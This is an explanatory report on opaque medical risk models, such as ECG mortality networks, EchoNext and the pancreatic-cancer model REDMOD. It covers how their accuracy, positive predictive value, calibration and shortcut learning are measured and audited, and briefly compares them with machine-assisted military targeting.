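# Medical risk models that use signals experts cannot interpret, and what they imply for trusting machines in targeting

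## What it means for a model to use factors that experts cannot interpret

Medical risk models are computer programs that use data about a patient, such as a scan, a heart tracing or laboratory results, to estimate how likely the patient is to have a disease or suffer some event. Some of the best-performing models are opaque, meaning that people can see the outputs but cannot say what any given output is based on. Raghunath, Ulloa Cerna and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neural networks can predict mortality from 12-lead electrocardiogram voltage data*, built such a model from electrocardiograms (ECGs), the routine tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Physicians had read some of these ECGs as normal, but the model marked a share of those as high risk, and the patients it flagged died within a year far more often than the rest. Three cardiologists who studied the tracings generally could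 not find the pattern.

Targeting is the process by which armed forces identify, select and approve persons or objects for attack. When software does part of the recognising, an officer with a flagged target is in the same position as a doctor with a risk score: both have to act, with lives at stake, on a result they may be unable to check. Medical researchers publish many of their tests, so outsiders can see what each kind of test can establish. In either field, software that ranks, flags or recommends while a person formally decides is a decision-support system.

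### How researchers build a risk model

These models are built with supervised machine learning, and *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes its general steps. Researchers first collect inputs, each paired with a label that gives the right answer. Raghunath and colleagues used the voltage readings of an ECG as the input and whether the patient had died within a year as the label. They had 1,775,926 recordings from 397,840 patients, and 194,845 of the recordings were followed by death within a year.

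The researchers then choose a neural network, which is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units, with an adjustable number, a weight, on each connection between units. The voltages go in at one end, each layer transforms the output of the layer before it, and a single number between 0 and 1 comes out at the other. At the start the weights have arbitrary values, so the outputs are useless. A loss function measures how far an output lies from the label. The ECG model used a standard one, binary cross-entropy:

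loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 if the patient lived, and p is the network's output. For a patient who died, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, so the loss is largest for predictions that are both confident and wrong. An algorithm, usually a version of gradient descent, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the average loss, moves each weight a small step in that direction, and repeats this on the next batch of examples.

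A large enough network can reach a low loss by memorising its examples, which would not help with new patients. Researchers therefore hold some cases back from training and measure accuracy on those. The ECG team divided its recordings into five parts and used each in turn as the test set. It also kept all of a patient's recordings in the same part, because otherwise the network might have scored well by matching a tracing to another from the same person.

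Nothing in this procedure refers to cardiology. The inputs are voltages, the labels come from hospital records and a death register, and the loss depends only on the gap between output and label. The model can therefore use any pattern in the voltages that narrows the gap, whether or not clinicians have a name for it. *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI* (Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) describes an older approach in which programmers, from the 1960s onward, wrote experts' knowledge into if-then rules that left a trace of the steps behind each conclusion. Those systems could use only clinicians' concepts, and they proved too weak for complicated problems.

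The nearest thing to a concept in a modern network is a feature, one of the numbers that the second-to-last layer produces and the last layer weights and adds up. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that these features carry no semantic information, so nobody can look at one and read off "enlarged heart". Training can still arrive at patterns that doctors know, although it doesn't have to. When a team led by Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, examined a newer ECG model for sudden cardiac death, many of the patterns behind its scores were already familiar to cardiologists, according to Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*.

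Philosophers disagree about whether the training procedure is opaque as well as the finished network. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) argues that only the network is, since the procedure is public and students on a first course often program it themselves. Stein and Raidl reply in effect that someone can have full access to the procedure without understanding what happens in it, because small changes in the starting weights or the training data can lead to quite different results. The disagreement matters little to a doctor with a risk score, because on either view reading the training code would not tell her which part of the tracing produced the score.

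### Three situations that "black box" runs together

Some models are opaque only because a company keeps them secret or because the person examining them cannot read code. Jenna Burrell listed both causes in a 2016 taxonomy, which Selbst and Barocas adapted and extended in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). These problems can be solved by disclosing the model or training the person, and neither is specific to machine learning. Three other difficulties remain even for an expert with complete access to the model.

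Experts may be unable to see the signal at all. Glocker and colleagues describe work by Gichoya and others in which neural networks identified patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with very high accuracy. Expert radiologists cannot do this, or at least are not trained to, according to Glocker and colleagues, and as of 2023 nobody had established which image features the networks relied on. An "unrecognised signal" may therefore be beyond human vision, or it may be something nobody has had a reason to look for.

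Experts may also be able to see a signal but not explain it. Obermeyer's team trained a second network to redraw low-risk ECGs, step by step, until the first network scored them as high risk. The redrawn tracings showed a slight slurring of the wave in aVL, one of the twelve standard views of the heart. No one had described this slurring in the medical literature, but a cardiologist can learn to look for it. Researchers have not settled why it accompanies sudden death. Heart scans of some high-risk patients showed diffuse scarring, which could explain it, but Scientific American reports that Obermeyer regards the link to scarring as preliminary until biopsies confirm it. Selbst and Barocas call such relationships nonintuitive, meaning that people can state them exactly but cannot explain them.

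In other models, experts can interpret each input but cannot follow how the model combines them. For comparison with their network, Raghunath and colleagues built a second model from 39 items that appear in ordinary ECG reports, among them heart rate, the width of the main spike and named abnormalities such as left bundle branch block. Any cardiologist can explain each item, but the model combined them by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees, which no one can do in their head. Selbst and Barocas call this inscrutability. They write that a model is easier to follow if its score changes in steady proportion to each input, or at least always in the same direction, if the score never jumps, and if there are few inputs. Tree models with 39 inputs usually have none of these properties.

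The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one difficulty can leave another unsolved. If a model is inscrutable, people need a usable description of its rules or a simpler model in its place. A description of the rules would not help with the slurred wave, which people can already describe but cannot explain physiologically. If a signal is unrecognised, someone first has to make the pattern visible. A single deep network can have all of these problems at once.

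Whether experts can interpret a signal depends on what they know at the time, and research can change that. *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* reported that a network trained to predict survival from microscope slides gave its highest risk scores to areas with a distinctive mixture of tumour and fat. *SARIFA and Lipid Metabolic Reprogramming in Prostate Cancer* notes that pathologists had not defined this pattern in advance; people interpreted it after it emerged from the model. Pathologists have since learned to score it themselves. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* found that it closely resembles a warning sign that other pathologists had discovered by eye. Researchers have linked that sign to changes in how tumours use fat.

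### Measures of accuracy

People can measure how often a model is right even when they cannot interpret the factors it uses. The ECG network returns a score, and its users must choose the threshold above which it flags a case. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. Raghunath and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 64% at a threshold of 0.25, compared with 54% and 90% at 0.75.

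The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the same recordings, the model built from the 39 routine items reached 0.77 and the network that used the raw voltages reached 0.82. The gap is evidence that the tracing contains predictive information missing from the routine report, but does not show what that information is.

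A doctor with a flagged patient wants to know something else, namely how likely this patient is to be a true case. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are true cases. It depends on the base rate, the share of true cases in the population to which people apply the model:

PPV = (sens × base rate) / (sens × base rate + (1 − spec) × (1 − base rate))

If a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is applied to 10,000 people, of whom 1% have the disease, it flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 990 of the 9,900 who are well. Its positive predictive value (PPV) is 90 / (90 + 990), or about 8%, so eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms. If 20% of the population had the disease, the same model would have a PPV of 69%.

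The ECG study shows the same effect with real numbers. Among tracings that physicians had read as normal, the network with age and sex added had an AUC of 0.84. At a threshold of 0.5, its sensitivity was 42%, its specificity 95% and its PPV 21%, which implies a base rate of about 3%. A flag therefore raised the estimated risk of death roughly sevenfold, but about four flags in five were still wrong. Whether such a model is accurate enough depends on what people mean to do with the flag, because a one-in-five chance that it is right is a good reason for a cheap further test but a poor reason for an irreversible act.

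### Ground truth, confounders and shortcuts

All these measures compare outputs with ground truth, the independently established outcome. Death is about as reliable a ground truth as medicine offers, and Raghunath and colleagues chose it partly because it depends little on clinical opinion. Other labels are less reliable. Quinn and colleagues cite an algorithm that used past health-care costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had historically received less care, so their costs were lower, and the algorithm wrongly predicted that they needed less. Testing it against cost records could not have exposed the error, because the records reflected the same disparity in care.

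A model can also match accurate labels for bad reasons. A confounder is a factor linked to both the input and the outcome that can create a misleading association between them. Suppose one hospital receives most of the severe cases of a disease, and its scanner leaves a faint mark on every image. The hospital is then a confounder, and the mark predicts severe disease although it has nothing to do with the body. A network that relies on the mark is using a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the collected data for reasons unrelated to the condition. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) lists hospital-specific markers, differences in image resolution and patients' demographic traits among the shortcuts that medical models may exploit.

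Testing a model on held-back cases gives little protection against shortcuts. If researchers split one collection of images at random, the scanner mark predicts disease in the test images just as it did in the training images, so the test doesn't expose the shortcut. Glocker and colleagues note that randomly split test data generally inherit the biases of the training data. The usual remedy is external validation, which tests the model on data from hospitals or populations that played no part in building it. The 2019 ECG study drew on a single regional health system and had no comparable outside data, whereas Obermeyer's team trained its model on Swedish records and also tested it on patients from the United States and Taiwan. A model that relies on a shortcut is much more likely to fail an external test, unless hospitals everywhere share the practice that produces the shortcut.

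Some misleading associations would probably pass even then. Quinn and colleagues describe a model for patients with lung infections that assigned low risk to people with asthma. Those patients did well because hospitals treated them intensively, but the model had no information about the treatment. The association was real in the records and might well appear in another hospital's records too. It would stop holding once doctors sent such patients home because of the low score. The developers could notice the problem because doctors understand asthma, but they would have no such warning with a signal that doctors did not recognise.

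One response to uninterpretable factors is to ask for a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterward, such as a heat map laid over a scan. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes many of these methods as attempts to model the model, imitating its results in a form that people can follow. Quinn and colleagues object that such an explanation must be inadequate, since a fully adequate one could replace the model. But an explanation can be useful without replacing the model, just as a street map helps people find their way without replacing the city. It does have to be accurate, and an explanation can look plausible to a clinician while misdescribing the computation that produced the score.

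## Retrospective studies in which models outperform experts or see what they do not

In a retrospective study, researchers run a model on data that hospitals collected earlier, after the outcomes are known. Raghunath and colleagues did this in their ECG study. The design is popular because researchers don't have to wait for patients to fall ill, and the model's errors don't harm patients. Researchers can also give clinicians the same records and see whether they or the model do better. Most claims that a model has found an unrecognised signal rest on retrospective studies, and how much these studies show depends a good deal on what the researchers compared the model with.

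### Hospital records and the Deep Patient model

*Deep Patient* (Miotto, Li and colleagues, 2016) tried to predict diseases from the electronic records of the Mount Sinai health system in New York. The team turned each patient's file up to the end of 2013 into a list of 41,072 items, including diagnoses, medicines, laboratory tests and topics in doctors' notes. For each patient, they blanked out a random share of the items and trained a neural network to compress the rest into 500 numbers from which it could rebuild the full list. Training compared the rebuilt list with the original, so this stage used no labels saying which disease came next. The team stacked three such networks, trained them on about 700,000 patients, and kept the final 500 numbers as a description of each patient. Separate models for 78 diseases then learned from 200,000 other patients which descriptions tended to precede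 each diagnosis.

The test covered 76,214 patients and the new diagnoses they received in 2014. The average AUC across the diseases was 0.773, compared with 0.659 for models that used the original lists. For schizophrenia, which no laboratory test detects, the AUC was 0.853, compared with 0.791. Miotto and colleagues described the learned features as "not easily interpretable" and proposed adding a second tool to help clinicians understand what drove a prediction. A doctor could read every item that went into the model, so although the learned features were inscrutable, the result doesn't establish that the files held a signal no doctor could have recognised.

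The team also compared its method only with other algorithms, not with doctors making the same predictions. The reported accuracy of 92.9% is easy to misread, because if 2% of patients develop a disease, a program that never predicts it is right 98% of the time. The F-score is more informative here. It combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases that are flagged, and is low if either is low. Deep Patient's F-score was 0.181 out of 1. That was about twice the score for the original lists, but low enough that many flags must have been wrong, many cases missed, or both.

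Another problem is that Deep Patient used how often doctors had ordered each laboratory test, but not the results. Doctors order tests because they suspect something, so the model may partly have been detecting their suspicions. Its poor performance on high blood pressure and uncomplicated diabetes, with AUCs below 0.6, fits this reading. Miotto and colleagues explained that doctors screen for these conditions at routine check-ups, so the frequency of the tests is a poor indicator of who has them. A model that predicts a diagnosis from the steps doctors take towards it can still be useful to a hospital, but its accuracy is not evidence that it detected something the doctors had missed.

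### Traits in photographs of the eye

Medical records contain what doctors have already thought and done. A photograph of the retina contains much less of this, which is one reason Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) made a stronger case for an unrecognised signal in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*. The team, mostly at Google, trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye. According to *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024), the networks predicted age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, body mass index and a measure of long-term blood sugar. Glocker and colleagues add major cardiac events to the list and describe the associations as previously unknown.

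No expert benchmark existed for most of these predictions, since eye doctors do not try to work out a patient's sex from a retina. Predicting sex has no medical use, because the patient's file already records it. But the label is reliable and the doctor's suspicions can hardly influence it, so success is good evidence that the photographs contain information nobody had looked for. Later researchers searched for the features that distinguish male from female retinas.

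The prediction of cardiac events is harder to interpret. Age, sex, smoking and blood pressure are all established risk factors for heart disease. If a network can estimate them from a photograph, it can predict heart attacks to some extent without detecting any new sign of a diseased heart. A model that can predict a trait may also do only somewhat better than chance. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* describes a later model for high blood pressure that performed better when given only the blood vessels extracted from each photograph. This suggests that the vessels hold at least part of the signal, but even with this change the model was right in about 61% of cases and had an AUC of 0.65.

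### Heart tracings that physicians read as normal

The 2019 ECG study by Raghunath and colleagues went further by asking experts to look for the signal. The final version, *Prediction of Mortality From 12-lead Electrocardiogram Voltage Data* (2020), describes a network trained on 1,169,662 tracings from 253,397 patients. When tested on 168,914 other patients, the network reached an AUC of 0.88 for death within a year. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events* (Musa and Musa, 2026), a review of thirteen such studies, reports that the network's AUC was 0.85 on tracings that physicians had read as normal. The hazard ratio for these tracings was 9.5, meaning that at any given time patients in the high-risk group were dying at 9.5 times the rate of the others.

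The researchers then showed three cardiologists pairs of normal-looking tracings, one from a patient who had died within the year and one from a patient who had not. The cardiologists were right in 55% to 68% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. They next studied 240 pairs with the answers marked, tried again, and scored between 50% and 75%. So at least one of them did no better than chance after practice, though another may have begun to notice a difference between the tracings.

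Raghunath and colleagues drew the pairs only from cases that the network had classified correctly, so its score on them was perfect by construction. The exercise therefore cannot measure how far the network outperforms a cardiologist. It tested whether cardiologists could see the pattern, and for the most part they could not. Even this conclusion needs some care, because the network had learned from more than a million tracings and the cardiologists from 240 pairs.

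Age complicates the result too. Old people are more likely to die within a year, and an ECG shows roughly how old someone is. Lima, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Deep neural network-estimated electrocardiographic age as a mortality predictor*, trained a network only to estimate age from Brazilian ECGs. On 218,169 patients held back from training, its estimates were off by 8.4 years on average. A statistical model that used only this estimate and the patient's real age and sex had an AUC of 0.80 for death within a year. The populations differ, so this figure can't be compared directly with Raghunath's 0.88, but it suggests that a large part of a high AUC for mortality can come from age and sex, which are already on the patient's chart.

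Lima and colleagues also found that patients whose ECGs made them look more than eight years older than they were died at 1.79 times the rate of patients whose estimated and real ages roughly agreed, after adjustment for real age and sex. Among patients with normal ECGs, the ratio was 1.53. The usual ECG measurements, such as heart rate and the width of the main spike, were too similar across the groups for a clinician to tell them apart. In a separate group of 14,263 Brazilian public servants, the ratio for normal ECGs was 1.63. But only 19 of the patients with older-looking ECGs had died, and once the researchers adjusted for blood pressure, diabetes and smoking, they could no longer rule out chance.

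### EchoNext and the cardiologists

Cardiologists do not normally predict death from an ECG, but more recent studies have compared models and experts on a diagnostic task with a definite answer. Researchers at Columbia University and NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital built EchoNext to detect structural heart disease, which includes heart failure and faulty valves. Doctors usually diagnose these conditions with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart that costs much more than an ECG. The team published its results in Nature, and Physics World's *Deep-learning model outperforms cardiologists in identifying hidden heart disease* (2025) gives the main figures. The team trained EchoNext on more than 1.2 million ECGs from 230,000 patients, using echocardiograms as the ground truth.

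On 3,200 ECGs, EchoNext scored 77% and 13 cardiologists scored 64%. Physics World describes the first number as the share of heart problems that the model flagged and the second as the cardiologists' accuracy, which are different quantities. It gives no specificity for either, so the comparison shows an advantage for the model but not how many false alarms came with it. The cardiologists also lacked information they would have in a clinic, where they can listen to the heart and ask about breathlessness. Pierre Elias, who led the project, learned in medical school that nobody can detect heart failure or valve disease from an ECG. He told Physics World that he had read more than 10,000 ECGs and still could not see what the model was picking up.

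The team also ran EchoNext on the ECGs of 85,000 patients. It put 9% of them, or about 7,650 people, in the high-risk group, and 55% of those later had their first echocardiogram. Almost three-quarters of these scans found disease, about twice the usual rate for a first scan. The model's positive predictive value is uncertain because nobody knows how many of the 45% without a scan had disease. It could be anywhere from about 41%, if none of them did, to about 86%, if all of them did. Patients who get a scan usually have a symptom that prompted it, so the true value is probably below three-quarters. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved EchoNext for six types of heart disease, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence brings AI-powered heart disease detection to doctors*.

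### REDMOD and pancreatic cancer

The clearest recent comparison with experts concerns pancreatic cancer, which doctors usually find too late to cure. In April 2026, researchers at the Mayo Clinic published a test of their model, REDMOD, in the journal Gut. They collected abdominal CT scans of people who later developed the cancer. Doctors had taken the scans for other reasons, and radiologists had judged them all normal.

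REDMOD outlines the pancreas on the scan without human help, then calculates 40 measures of the tissue's texture, each a formula applied to the brightness of the image. A combination of several learned models turns these measures into a score. Anyone can write down the formulas, but a radiologist looking at the scan cannot see their values, and nobody has a medical description of the combined pattern. In Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier*, the senior researcher Ajit Goenka describes the signal as beyond what humans can detect.

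According to BMJ Group, which publishes the journal, the study included 219 patients who were later diagnosed with cancer and 1,243 people who remained free of it for up to three years. HealthDay (2026) reports that the model was trained on 156 cases and 813 controls and tested on 63 cases and 430 controls. On the test set, REDMOD had an AUC of 0.82. It flagged 73.0% of the cancers, at a median of 475 days before diagnosis, while radiologists flagged 38.9%. For scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, the figures were 68% and 23%. The radiologists' 38.9% came from a second reading, since radiologists had already read all of these scans once without raising concern.

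REDMOD raised more false alarms than the radiologists. Live Science gives its specificity as 81.1%, compared with 92.2% for them. It is unlikely that REDMOD caught more cancers simply because it flagged more scans. If the radiologists had also flagged, at random, about 12% of the scans they had passed, their specificity would have dropped to the model's 81%, but their sensitivity would have risen only to about 46%, compared with the model's 73%. Radiologists told to be less strict would do better than random flagging, but they would have to do much better to match the model. The scans very probably contain information that the radiologists did not use.

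The size of the advantage is uncertain. The 73% represents 46 of 63 patients, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 82%. The result for scans more than two years old is based on even fewer patients. BMJ Group states that the researchers matched the groups by age, sex and scan date, yet the people who developed cancer were on average 69 years old and the others 64. The pancreas changes with age, so some of the difference in texture may have been due to age rather than cancer. The researchers acknowledge that the patients were not ethnically diverse.

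Two further checks provide less support for REDMOD than they appear to. In the first, the model gave the same answer for 90% to 92% of scans as it did for scans of the same patients taken some months earlier. This shows that its score does not vary at random, but a shortcut that depends on the hospital's scanner would be just as stable. In the second, the team ran the model on two outside groups of 539 and 80 people, all without pancreatic cancer, and it correctly cleared 81.3% and 87.5% of them. Because nobody in these groups had the disease, this check could measure how often the model raises false alarms but not whether it finds cancers.

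### What a flag means outside the test set

Cancer was far more common in the REDMOD test than it is in the population. Of the 493 people, 63 had the disease, a base rate of 12.8%. With a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 81.1%, the formula for the positive predictive value gives:

PPV = (0.73 × 0.128) / (0.73 × 0.128 + 0.189 × 0.872) ≈ 0.36

In the test, 46 flags were right and about 81 were false, so roughly 36% were right. If a hospital ran the same model on 100,000 people, of whom 1 in 1,000 had the disease, the model would flag 73 of the 100 who were ill. It would also flag 18.9% of the 99,900 who were not, or about 18,900 people. About 0.4% of the flags would be right, or one in 260.

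| | REDMOD | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 73.0% | 38.9% |
| Specificity | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| PPV in the test set (12.8% ill) | 36% | 42% |
| PPV if 1% are ill | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| PPV if 0.1% are ill | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| False alarms per 100,000 people if 0.1% are ill | about 18,900 | about 7,800 |

The radiologists' flags are slightly more likely to be correct than REDMOD's at every base rate, but REDMOD finds nearly twice as many cancers. The choice between them depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed cancer.

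*Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review of the field, argues that researchers must report performance at the base rate of the population where they mean to use a model. It cites a pooled analysis of 15 studies of texture-based models, which found an average sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 93%, both higher than REDMOD's. The results varied widely between studies, and even if the averages are accurate, the PPV would be about 1.2% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Models that use patients' records to look for the cancer had PPVs below 1% in the general population.

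Nobody involved proposes to scan everyone. Tatjana Crnogorac-Jurcevic, a Queen Mary University of London researcher who was not involved in the study, told Live Science that general screening is not feasible but that doctors could monitor high-risk groups, such as people with a family history or newly diagnosed diabetes. The base rate would be higher in such a group, but it would match the test set's only if about one person in eight in the group were going to develop the cancer.

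### What happens at other hospitals

Many retrospective studies lack external validation. Of the thirteen studies that Musa and Musa reviewed, six tested their models only on data from the same source as their training data.

*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test of EchoNext. Researchers who had no part in building the model took EchoNext-Mini, a smaller version released by its developers, and ran it unchanged on 45,878 patients from a hospital in Boston. Its AUC for structural heart disease was 0.790, compared with 0.820 on the developers' own test data. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* reports a similarly small drop for a model that detects hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle.

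| Model and outcome | AUC on the developers' test data | AUC elsewhere | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoNext-Mini, structural heart disease | 0.82 | 0.79 (Boston) | Otabor and colleagues |
| ECG model for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy | 0.96 | 0.92 (Bern, Oxford and Seoul) | *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* |
| ECG-MACE, death within a year | 0.89 | 0.83 (a second institution) | Musa and Musa |
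| SEER, cardiovascular death within five years | 0.83 | 0.78 and 0.83 (two outside groups) | Musa and Musa |
| PreOpNet, death within 30 days of a procedure | 0.83 | 0.71 (Basel) | Musa and Musa |

A model that relied entirely on the quirks of one hospital's equipment would fall to about 0.5 at another hospital. None of these did, so most of what they use must be present in more than one place. PreOpNet's performance dropped the most, but that does not by itself prove it had learned a shortcut. The patients in Basel were all undergoing high-risk surgery, and similar patients are harder to rank by risk.

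The AUC also doesn't measure calibration, which matters to anyone who reads the score as a probability. A model is well calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a 40% risk, about 40% turn out to be ill. Otabor and colleagues found that EchoNext-Mini was reasonably well calibrated for structural heart disease as a whole but poorly calibrated for the individual conditions. It gave the Boston patients an average probability of 40% for aortic stenosis, a narrowing of one of the heart's valves, when 5% had it. For fluid around the heart, the average was 39%, when 0.6% had it. The scores still ranked patients reasonably well, but a doctor who read them as probabilities would have greatly overestimated these risks. The model was also poorly calibrated on the developers' own data, so the problem was in the released model and not in the move to Boston. A simple correction based on how common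 each condition had been in the training data largely fixed it.

Pancreatic models may have lost accuracy as the tests became more realistic. *Potential of artificial intelligence in the risk stratification for and early detection* describes an earlier model by Sovanlal Mukherjee, also the first author of the REDMOD study. It had an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.66 for radiologists, on scans of 155 people who later developed cancer and 265 who did not. People had outlined the pancreas by hand in that study. REDMOD, which outlines the pancreas itself and drew on scans from several institutions, reached 0.82. Easier or more uniform scans in the earlier study might explain the gap, but its higher share of cases cannot, since the AUC does not depend on the base rate.

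### Whether the signal is biological and whether acting on it helps

The best of these studies give good evidence that the data contain predictive information experts miss, but much weaker evidence about what that information is. Part of REDMOD's accuracy may still come from a shortcut, because its outside tests included nobody with the cancer. Other studies start from something a radiologist can name. *Predicting Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma Occurrence Up to 10 Years in Advance* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used features of the main pancreatic duct, a known anatomical structure that anyone who doubts the result can at least examine.

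Retrospective studies cannot show that patients would live longer if doctors acted on the flag, because the doctors in the records never saw it. REDMOD's lead of 475 days could save lives if it led to earlier treatment. BMJ Group cites modelling in which survival more than doubles if the share of cancers found while still localised rises from 10% to 50%. But the model flags scans on which radiologists can see no tumour, so a surgeon would have no visible target for a biopsy, and removing the pancreas of everyone flagged would mean operating mostly on healthy people. Doctors would probably repeat the scans and wait. If they then found the cancer a few months sooner, the patient would live longer after diagnosis even if treatment did not change the date of death. The Mayo team has begun a trial in people at raised risk that will record false positives and clinical outcomes, according to the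 Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment*.

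## Audits and experiments that ask what the signal is

A retrospective test can show that a scan contains predictive information, but not where the information comes from. The texture that REDMOD measures in a pancreas could reflect early cancer, the patient's age or the hospital's scanner. Researchers try to tell these explanations apart with audits, in which they change the data or the task so that each explanation would lead to a different result, then run the model again.

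### Testing at another hospital, and predicting the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

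The 0.931 was suspicious because the same network reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH when the team scored the two hospitals separately. It did better on the combined images because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. The AUC compares pairs of cases, one with pneumonia and one without, and in about 73% of the combined pairs the patient with pneumonia was from Mount Sinai and the other was from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would get all of those pairs right without looking at the lungs. When Zech and colleagues tried this, they got an AUC of 0.861.

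The shortcut works only if a network can tell the hospitals apart, so the team trained another network solely for that task. It correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because many other parts of the image also identified the hospital. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of an image's 49 regions were each enough for the network to name the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suggest that differences in settings, processing or file compression could leave such traces throughout an image.

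This showed that the pneumonia network could have used the hospital's identity, but not that it had. To test that, the researchers built five training groups, with 10,000 patients from each hospital in every group. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% but varied how unevenly the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training: Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
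|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the pneumonia rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals where it was trained. When they were unequal, it seemed to improve at the training hospitals but did worse in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the figures in the last column are imprecise, but the gap between the two AUCs was statistically significant in all four unequal groups. A single drop in accuracy at a new hospital could have many causes. This experiment is much better evidence because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the effect change too.

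A shortcut can inflate a model's reported accuracy without making the model worse than the alternatives. In the original experiment, the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, while two networks each trained on one hospital scored 0.756 and 0.725. The margins of error overlap, but there is no sign that the network with the shortcut learned less about pneumonia.

Researchers were more tempted to pool images in this way when studying COVID-19. If all the infected patients in a collection come from one source and all the healthy ones from another, a model can score perfectly by recognising the source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) audited COVID-19 models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. According to *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, they showed that the models could exploit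 confounders instead of signs of disease. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical imaging, also reports that COVID-19 models had learned which institution an image came from.

### Traces of treatment

Testing a model at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if that hospital does things differently. Doctors everywhere treat their sickest patients more intensively, and models can pick up the results of the treatment. The best-known example is a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Caruana and colleagues (2015) could see this because their model added up a separate contribution from each factor, so a doctor could look up asthma and find that it lowered the predicted risk. In the 1990s, a program that learned if-then rules had produced the same relationship as a rule anyone could read.

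A deep network has no entry that shows how asthma affects its risk score. An auditor who suspected a problem with how the network treats asthma could change "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's record and see which way the score moved. This works on records because each fact has its own field. With a CT scan, the auditor would first have to find out which pixels to change.

Medical images sometimes show the treatment, which a model can use as a shortcut to the diagnosis. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by putting a drain into the chest, and the drain shows up on later X-rays. Researchers can test for this shortcut by comparing a model's performance on images with and without a drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier audit in which a network had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images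 without. The lower figure applies to patients who have not yet been treated, and they are the ones who most need the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues warn that models with such shortcuts may generalise well to other hospitals and still have little clinical use.

### Predicting something the image should not contain

Another way to audit a method is to give it a task it should fail. In 2024 a team led by Peter Schilling, an orthopaedic surgeon at Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The X-rays came from a large American arthritis study and numbered over 25,000, according to Medical Economics. ZME Science reports accuracies of 63% for beans and 73% for beer. Those percentages are hard to judge without knowing how many patients avoided each, but a 2026 commentary, *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*,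 describes the accuracy as moderate.

According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't*, the researchers found that networks trained to predict diet from knee X-rays often rely on differences in equipment or markers of the clinic where the X-ray was taken. A network could also learn to predict the year of the X-ray. Diets vary by region, so a network that can recognise the clinic can predict who eats beans better than chance. Some of the signal might also come from the knee itself. Men's and women's knees differ, for instance, so a network that could recognise sex would have some information about who drinks beer, even if beer has no effect on knees.

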